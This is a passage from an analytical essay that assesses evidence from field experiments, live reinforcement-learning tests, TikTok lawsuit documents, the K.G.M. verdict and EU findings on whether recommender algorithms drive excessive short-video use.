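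In *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized trial with 7,750 students on Freadom, an app that teaches English to children in India. They added a basic recommender to one section of the app. It used a form of collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories have liked. Engagement rose by 60% in that section but by only 14% in the app as a whole.

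When Freadom later used the recommender for five months, most of the gains came in a student's first weeks. Once students had read the stories that suited them best, the remaining ones were a poorer match. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of content came to limit engagement more than the algorithm's sophistication did. TikTok is much less likely to run out of suitable videos, so a better algorithm may remain useful there for longer.

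Recommendations can have a large effect on watch time even when they ignore the user's history. In the Dailymotion test described earlier, choosing videos to fit the article on the page raised watch time per visitor by 19% compared with random videos (*Every Article Deserves a Video*). Random videos are a weak baseline, though, and the test did not include a list of popular videos for comparison.

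The case study in *WatchLens*, described earlier, used an even simpler rule, which recommended more videos from the category on the screen. Thirty university students used the site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. Each student got recommendations from this rule on two days and an even mix of categories on the other two, and half got the mix first.

| Median across participants | Even mix | Same category |
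|---|---|---|
| Time on each video | 34 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |
| Watch time per session | 11.7 minutes | 18.0 minutes |

The same-category rule, which involved no learning, made sessions 54% longer by watch time, mostly because students spent longer on each video. Students were about equally likely to leave the site after a video under either rule. But they had agreed to a minimum amount of use, so the study can't show whether they would have chosen to watch more per day or whether they regretted the longer sessions.

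### Live tests of reinforcement learning

None of these comparisons tests long-horizon optimization, the top of the ladder. Live tests of reinforcement learning come closer.

YouTube was an early test site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how engineers there used REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely if high rewards followed it in the past. They trained it on records from an older recommender, which had shown some videos far more often than others. To correct for this, they weighted each record by a ratio:

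chance that the new policy picks the video ÷ chance that the old policy picked it

If the old policy picked a video 1% of the time and the new one would pick it 3% of the time, the record counts three times as much. With this correction, the system nominated nearly three times as many videos from outside the ranks that had historically been at the top. A second correction, which accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% over the previous version.

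The previous version already used reinforcement learning, so the 0.85% does not measure the benefit of planning. The survey notes that the original paper did not measure that benefit separately. People may have watched more only because they had a wider choice of videos.

Correcting for the old policy also becomes harder when a system optimizes over longer sequences of recommendations, because the ratios for each step have to be multiplied together. If the ratio is 2 at each of ten steps, the weight is 1,024, and a single unusual session can dominate training. Matveev and colleagues therefore limit how many ratios they multiply. This is one practical reason a real system may not learn the slow strategies that recommenders learn in simulations.

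SlateQ, another method tested on YouTube, was designed specifically for long-term engagement. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes the problem it solves, which is that there are too many possible sets of videos to evaluate. An app that shows ten videos at a time from a pool of 1,000 has more than 10²³ sets to choose from. SlateQ estimates the long-term value of each video separately, then weights these values by how likely the user is to choose each video and combines them. The live experiment showed that the method could run at YouTube's scale. The experiment is therefore evidence that a major platform has tried to optimize for long-term engagement, regardless of how large the benefit was.

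Ben Ayed and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a recommender that plans and one that doesn't. They tested a system that plans to the end of a session against a one-step model on a video streaming platform. The planning system started as a copy of a one-step model, with the same network design except for its output, and was then trained in a simulator to predict total reward instead of immediate reward. With the planning system, the number of videos that users watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%. Session depth rose by 4.71% in sessions with at least ten interactions.

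This result is the strongest support for Crook in this section. The planning system learned from simulated users whose reactions came from the one-step model, so it had little extra information about people. Its advantage probably came from using the same information to look further ahead, though its training also included a new way of trying out unfamiliar videos, which may have contributed. A ten-second view shows little engagement, and 15.81% more such views doesn't mean 15.81% more time. The system also looked ahead only to the end of a session, which is far short of planning to bring someone back the next day.

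A test at Kuaishou measured return visits. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns the long-run value of a viewer's relationship with a creator. In principle, it could learn to introduce people to creators they will return for, even if another video would hold their attention longer today. Kuaishou gave it to 20% of its short-video feed's users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

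For someone who spends 100 minutes a day in the app, 0.083% is five seconds. The gain in retention is about two extra returning users in every 10,000. These effects matter to a company of Kuaishou's size, but they are a very small part of anyone's overuse.

Improvements not specifically related to planning have produced similar gains. *NEXT* (2026) describes a model that examines what a video shows and reasons about what would make a good follow-up. Adding it to a short-video platform with about 100 million users raised watch time by 0.53%. In *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026), a model that considers when people act during a video, such as whether they press "like" early or late, raised watch time by 0.11%.

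| Live test | What changed | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (REINFORCE) | Correction for showing several videos | Earlier reinforcement learning | Watch time +0.85% |
| Ben Ayed and colleagues | Planning to the end of a session | One-step model | Views over ten seconds +15.81% |
| Kuaishou | Long-run value of creators to viewers | Existing system | Watch time +0.131% |
| *NEXT* | Reasoning about follow-up videos | Existing system | Watch time +0.53% |
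| *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling* | Timing of users' actions | Earlier prediction model | Watch time +0.11% |

### Why a small gain is not the total effect of learning

In these tests, the comparison group's recommender was already learning from users, so the tests measure only what one more improvement adds. The table therefore doesn't show that learning hardly matters.

Testing a new version of a learning recommender against the current one gives almost no information about how much time learning adds in total. Suppose people would use an app for 65 minutes a day with its current recommender and 65.1 minutes with a new version. The test would show a gain of 0.15%. If people would use the app for 40 minutes when it showed everyone the same popular videos, learning would add about 25 minutes in total. If the popular videos kept them on the app for 64 minutes instead, learning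 would add only about one minute, but the test would still show a gain of 0.15%.

Small gains can also accumulate. Twenty improvements of 0.3% each would raise use by about 6% if their effects multiplied. Adding up published results would be unreliable because companies are more likely to publish successful tests and improvements can overlap. Netflix's 60-day experiment avoids both problems for the company's own releases by testing them all together.

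Planning may also add little because the older systems already contain some of it. Krueger and colleagues' simulations suggested that companies may have built it in by repeatedly keeping the version of the feed that performed best. A reinforcement learner that found the same strategy would show no gain over the system it replaced.

### Reminders to sleep that increased late-night use

In the sleep-reminder experiment mentioned in the first section, Luo and colleagues tried to follow a recommender as it learned from a change in its data. The experiment ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where a typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day and receives about 400 videos.

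For the campaign, 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, recorded reminders of less than 30 seconds in which they spoke to viewers as if to a friend. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform boosted these reminders between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one. In the boosted group, 18.5% of users had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2.3% in the control group.

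The increases reported earlier, 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use, come from comparing 100,000 users from each group. For a typical user, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day. The effects lasted well beyond the campaign:

| Difference from the control group | Campaign week | One week later | Four weeks later | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
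| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No significant difference |

The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from those above because Luo and colleagues calculated them from weekly instead of daily data. The late-night effect is statistically clear in every week, but the effect on total use after the campaign is much less certain.

Two checks suggest that the boost worked as intended. The groups did not differ among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., or in how long people watched live streams, which the boost didn't affect. Weak evidence also suggests that the message worked for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, the boosted group used it about 2% less at night, although this could be due to chance.

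If the whole effect came from the additional people who received a clip, their late-night use rose by 93% and their total use by 13.5%, or about 15 minutes a day. Half a minute of a celebrity saying good night seems unlikely to cause such a large increase directly, so Luo and colleagues looked for something that would amplify the clip's effect.

### A taste the system had under-served

Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it rarely had a chance to find out. Luo and colleagues call the result an "inaction zone", in which ordinary viewing never provides enough evidence to change the feed. In their model, the system's new estimate of a taste is a weighted average:

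new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true taste

The weight ω (omega) is larger when the data are more informative. Updating has a cost, so the system changes the feed only if its estimate moves far enough. Suppose celebrity videos should ideally make up 6% of someone's feed, the system's estimate is 2%, and it ignores any change of less than one percentage point. With ω = 0.1, an ordinary week moves the estimate to 2.4%, and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves to 4% and the feed changes. The new feed suits the user better, so they keep watching more after the campaign ends.

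Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the logs recorded larger shares of games, anime, sports and astrology in the boosted group's feeds than in the control group's, and smaller shares of books, cars, farming and news. In general, a category gained more if, before the experiment, it had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. One would expect this if the system had updated its estimates of these users' interests.

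Novelty is a weaker explanation. If people had stayed up because the clips were new and surprising, the effect should have centered on the clips and faded soon after they disappeared. But late-night use was still higher two months later. Luo and colleagues also reject persuasion, because the effect of a message that made late-night entertainment more attractive should have worn off too.

They take a subtler form of persuasion more seriously. The clips may have acted as advertisements for celebrities, giving people a stronger taste for related videos. To test this, they separated what the system recommended from how often people watched what it recommended:

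videos played = videos recommended × share of them that people played

The recommendations had shifted toward categories related to celebrities, but the share of videos that people played rose slightly in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. If the clips had worked as advertisements, that share should have risen most for videos related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category as well as between categories.

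One weak point in the evidence is celebrity entertainment, which should have been among the biggest winners. It made up about 2% of the feed, and after the campaign that share was only 0.58% higher, in relative terms, than in the control group. At 400 videos a day, that is one extra celebrity video every three weeks. The relative increase for games was nearly seven times as large. The system may have learned something about these users, but it doesn't seem to have been mainly that they wanted more celebrity videos.

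Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system would have had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

Habit is a more serious alternative explanation. If the campaign led people to stay up later for a week, some may have continued out of habit, just as people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut back on phone use kept using their phones less after the payments ended. The late-night effect halved in the first week after the campaign and then declined slowly, roughly as a fading habit would.

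Luo and colleagues reply that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns and would not reshape the feed across dozens of categories. But they calculate each category's share of the feed from videos watched at all hours. If people watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. and more news and farming videos at breakfast, staying up later would change the mix in the same direction, even if the recommender learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help rule this out.

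### Strategy or better matching

If Luo and colleagues are right, the experiment supports part of Crook's claim. The campaign's stated purpose was to reduce late-night use, but the system learned from it and increased that use. Nobody at the platform wrote a rule linking sleep reminders to games or anime. An app with a fixed list of each user's favorite topics could not have reacted this way, so the lasting increase would be an effect of learning.

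It would not be evidence of a long-term strategy, however. In Luo and colleagues' model, the system chooses the feed that best fits its current estimate of a person's taste, without giving up any engagement now to gain more later. It showed the celebrity clips because staff had raised their scores. A system that planned ahead might have tested such clips on its own to gather information, but this one apparently lacked that information until the campaign supplied it.

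Better matching can still lead to excessive use. The extra viewing was between 1 and 5 a.m., when many people would probably rather be asleep, and the platform had described late-night use as unhealthy. But Luo and colleagues did not ask users whether they regretted the extra viewing. Some may have worked night shifts and appreciated the better recommendations.

A platform could test how much of the effect depends on learning by running the campaign again with four groups. Half the users would get the boost, and within each half, the recommender would learn from the campaign week's viewing for some users and ignore it for the others. If late-night use stayed high only where the system had learned from the boosted users' responses, Luo and colleagues' explanation would be correct. If it stayed equally high where the system had ignored those responses, habit or a change in people's tastes would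 be the better explanation.

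## Company documents, court cases and regulators' findings

Platforms can test a change on millions of users, but they choose which results to publish. Lawsuits have revealed a few of the unpublished results. In October 2024, news organizations reported on redacted passages from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok that quote the company's internal documents. The state's lawyers chose the quotations to support their case, so they had little reason to include results that favored TikTok.

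### A test of TikTok's time prompts

Louisville Public Media (2024) reported on an experiment with a tool that, by default, prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. With the tool, teenagers' average time on TikTok fell by about 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. According to the complaint, TikTok had expected a much larger drop, which it had approved as acceptable, but it did not redesign the tool afterward. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a TikTok project manager as saying the tool's goal was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage."

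Teenagers may have been unhappy with 107 minutes even though the effect was small. In the Danish trial described earlier, teenagers who had to wait six seconds before opening social media cut their use by 36%. The two figures come from different samples and cover different apps, but they suggest that the kind of interruption matters a great deal, since a prompt that people can dismiss leaves the next video one tap away.

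The test also can't show what kept teenagers on TikTok past the prompt. Nothing in the reports suggests that the feed, autoplay or endless scrolling differed between teenagers with and without the tool.

### 260 videos

TikTok also looked for the point at which new users tend to stay. It called this the "habit moment" and placed it at 260 videos or more in the first week, according to KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an Associated Press story. Kentucky's investigators wrote that an average user is likely to become addicted "in under 35 minutes", as quoted in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

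The 35-minute figure comes from multiplying 260 videos by eight seconds, the length of some of TikTok's shortest videos. At the pace users in a study by Zannettou and colleagues watched on their first day, 260 videos would take about 70 minutes, spread over two or three days. The word "addicted" also comes from the investigators. TikTok was studying how to retain users, and people who keep returning to an app don't necessarily want to use it less.

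The 260-video figure is weak evidence about causes. People who like TikTok from the start will reach that many sooner and would probably stay anyway. If watching 260 videos does make people stay, it could be because they formed a habit or because the recommender had learned enough to hold their attention. Vombatkere and colleagues found that the personalized share of the feed stopped rising after about 100 videos, which gives little support to the explanation based on learning, although their measure was crude.

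### What employees thought was responsible

TikTok's own staff gave different explanations for its success. One, in excerpts released by the Nebraska Attorney General's Office, which is also suing the company, was "many coercive design tactics", including infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. But an unnamed executive quoted in the Kentucky complaint said that kids watch TikTok because the algorithm is "really good", and worried about how this affected sleep, eating and eye contact (ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*).

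The Nebraska excerpts suggest that design explains excessive use, while the executive's remark points to the recommender, but neither quotation comes with a measurement. The executive may have known of internal tests or may just have been repeating a common opinion about TikTok. Even if the remark is right, it gives Crook little support, because a "really good" algorithm could be one that matches videos to tastes well.

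*The Kaley G. M. Social Media Trial*, a podcast from the law firm Barclay Damon (2026), quotes company documents that lawyers found in a case against Instagram and YouTube. In one, an Instagram employee wrote "We're basically pushers" and said that people were bingeing so much they could no longer feel the reward. Another is a YouTube strategy memo about attracting children before their teens to win teenagers later.

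Such messages are good evidence that some employees saw a conflict between heavy use and users' interests. They also support Crook's second condition, that the system is adversarial to some of its users, because they make it more plausible that platforms were pursuing use at users' expense. They don't support his third condition. A company that wants people to stay longer will work on ranking, autoplay and notifications at the same time, so its intention doesn't show which of them increases use. Some may not increase it at all. In the trial by Dekker and colleagues, turning off notifications for a week made no measurable difference to phone use.

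### The KGM trial

The Instagram and YouTube messages came out in the first US lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said the platforms' design had made her use them compulsively from age six. She blamed infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, among other features, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial.

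Her lawyers had to work around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to rule that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred any claim of harm from recommended content. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl refused because California procedure doesn't allow such a ruling on only part of a claim.

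Kuhl reasoned that endless scrolling could go before a jury because it affects how people use a platform, whatever the content. In her view, a company can be liable for it even if it made someone keep watching harmful posts. K.G.M. had testified that endless scrolling harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. An expert witness had concluded that features of this kind could cause such harm. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether they had harmed K.G.M.

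The jury instructions treated design features differently from recommendations. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, reports that jurors could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to the plaintiff, K.G.M., or for letting such content appear. They could hold it liable for a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation, if the company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. The features at issue included endless scrolling on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube. Her lawyers also pointed to notifications and beauty filters (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)).

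On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the risks. It answered yes to all seven questions on the verdict form for each company, TPI Media Group reported. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the liability to Meta and 30% to Google (Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*).

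Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on June 9. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July and will submit their arguments later (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). Calvert expects a central issue to be whether Section 230 should have stopped the case before trial.

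### Why the verdict doesn't favor autoplay over the algorithm

The jury blamed endless scrolling and autoplay, but it wasn't free to blame recommendations, so the verdict doesn't show which contributed more to K.G.M.'s overuse. The jury could have returned the same verdict if the recommender had caused most of the overuse and endless scrolling a smaller but still substantial part.

Several causes can also meet the "substantial factor" test at once, much as they can meet Crook's third condition. If some of her overuse happened only because the app combined endless scrolling with an adaptive feed, a court could reasonably call either feature a substantial factor in it.

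K.G.M. testified that Instagram's content was the reason she chose it over Facebook, which hints at such an interaction. Facebook also has an endless feed, so if endless scrolling could keep people on a platform regardless of content, it's hard to see why it didn't keep her on Facebook too. Kuhl answered that people may start using a platform for one reason and continue for another. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how much the features would have mattered on a feed she found dull.

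The jury was also considering harm to one person, including anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, not how many minutes of use she would have cut on reflection. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, which Calvert quotes, noted that she had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which can make mental illness more likely. Jurors could not observe how K.G.M. would have fared on Instagram without endless scrolling, so they had to rely on her testimony, experts and documents.

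The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, also quoted by Calvert, objected that television series and novels use cliffhangers for the same purpose. This may be a good argument against liability, and as a claim about causes it fits Bao's results on serial dramas.

### Two European findings against TikTok

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, was free to consider the recommender. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks that their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on addictive design in February 2026 and on its recommender in November. (Another, in July, concerned the protection of minors.)

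| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of TikTok | Endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender | The recommender |
| Main concern | Compulsive use | Repeated exposure to content about, for example, sadness or body image |
| Changes the Commission wants | Disable endless scrolling over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Give more weight to stated preferences, stop relying on viewing time, make controls easier to reach |
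| TikTok's reply | "Categorically false and entirely meritless" | "Fundamentally inaccurate" |

Neither finding is final. TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research and interviews with experts for its February finding. According to the European Commission's press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a constant supply of new content can put users on "autopilot". The Commission also criticized TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. How often people open the app is a sensible thing to measure, because frequent returns most distinguished the likely addicted users in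 the study by Yang and colleagues.

The Commission found that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the 1.5-minute effect in the Kentucky complaint. TikTok rejected the Commission's entire description of its platform and promised to challenge the findings "through every means available to us" (Broadband Breakfast's *EU Accuses TikTok of 'Addictive Design' that Harms Children*).

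The Commission's legal question was whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risk from these features, so it didn't need to determine how much each one contributed to excessive use. If the four together added 40 minutes of excessive use a day, the Commission could reach the same conclusion whether the recommender accounted for 5 of those minutes or 35. If TikTok then changed the scrolling, the breaks and the recommender on the same day as a remedy, a fall in total use wouldn't show which change had worked.

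### A finding about the recommender alone

In November, EU officials did single out TikTok's recommender. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials distinguished the case from those about notifications and endless scrolling, and described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concentrated on legal videos that followed TikTok's rules, including dieting trends whose individual clips look harmless.

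EU regulators concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that steering a TikTok feed away from a topic often didn't last. TikTok replied that the regulators' findings "distort our platform's architecture" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

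This seems to be the official finding closest to Crook's claim, but it concerns a harm other than excessive use. A teenager who watches 20 minutes of extreme dieting clips a day could be badly affected without using TikTok for longer than they would choose. The November finding would not cover someone who loses three hours a night to a varied mix of comedy and football, even though they would be overusing the app.

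The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a simple mechanism in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This requires a system that responds to users, but not one that plans. An official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm." Such testing can reasonably show that feeds become repetitive, but it would not be enough to show whether a feed narrows because of basic taste-matching or because the system has learned that narrowing leads to more use later.

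TikTok may already have better data on whether breaking up runs of similar videos reduces use, as Xu and colleagues predicted from simulated users. Martin, citing Bloomberg, reports that when the company introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it left about 10% of its users without them as a control group. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing its time on the app with everyone else's would show whether the changes reduced use. They targeted only certain subjects, though, so the effect on an average user could be small.

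The Commission's proposal to drop viewing time as a signal would make a more interesting experiment. The recommender would still learn from likes, follows and stated preferences and adapt to each user, but it would no longer favor videos because people watch them longer. This is close to the test of goal-directedness suggested earlier. TikTok could make the change for a random half of its European users and let both halves set limits on their future use.

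Even then, viewing time is both what the recommender is built to increase and information about what people like. A recommender without it would also make worse predictions, so people might use it less only because the videos were duller. To separate these effects, a third group could get a recommender that still learns people's tastes from past viewing time but ranks videos by how likely users are to say afterward that they were glad to have watched.
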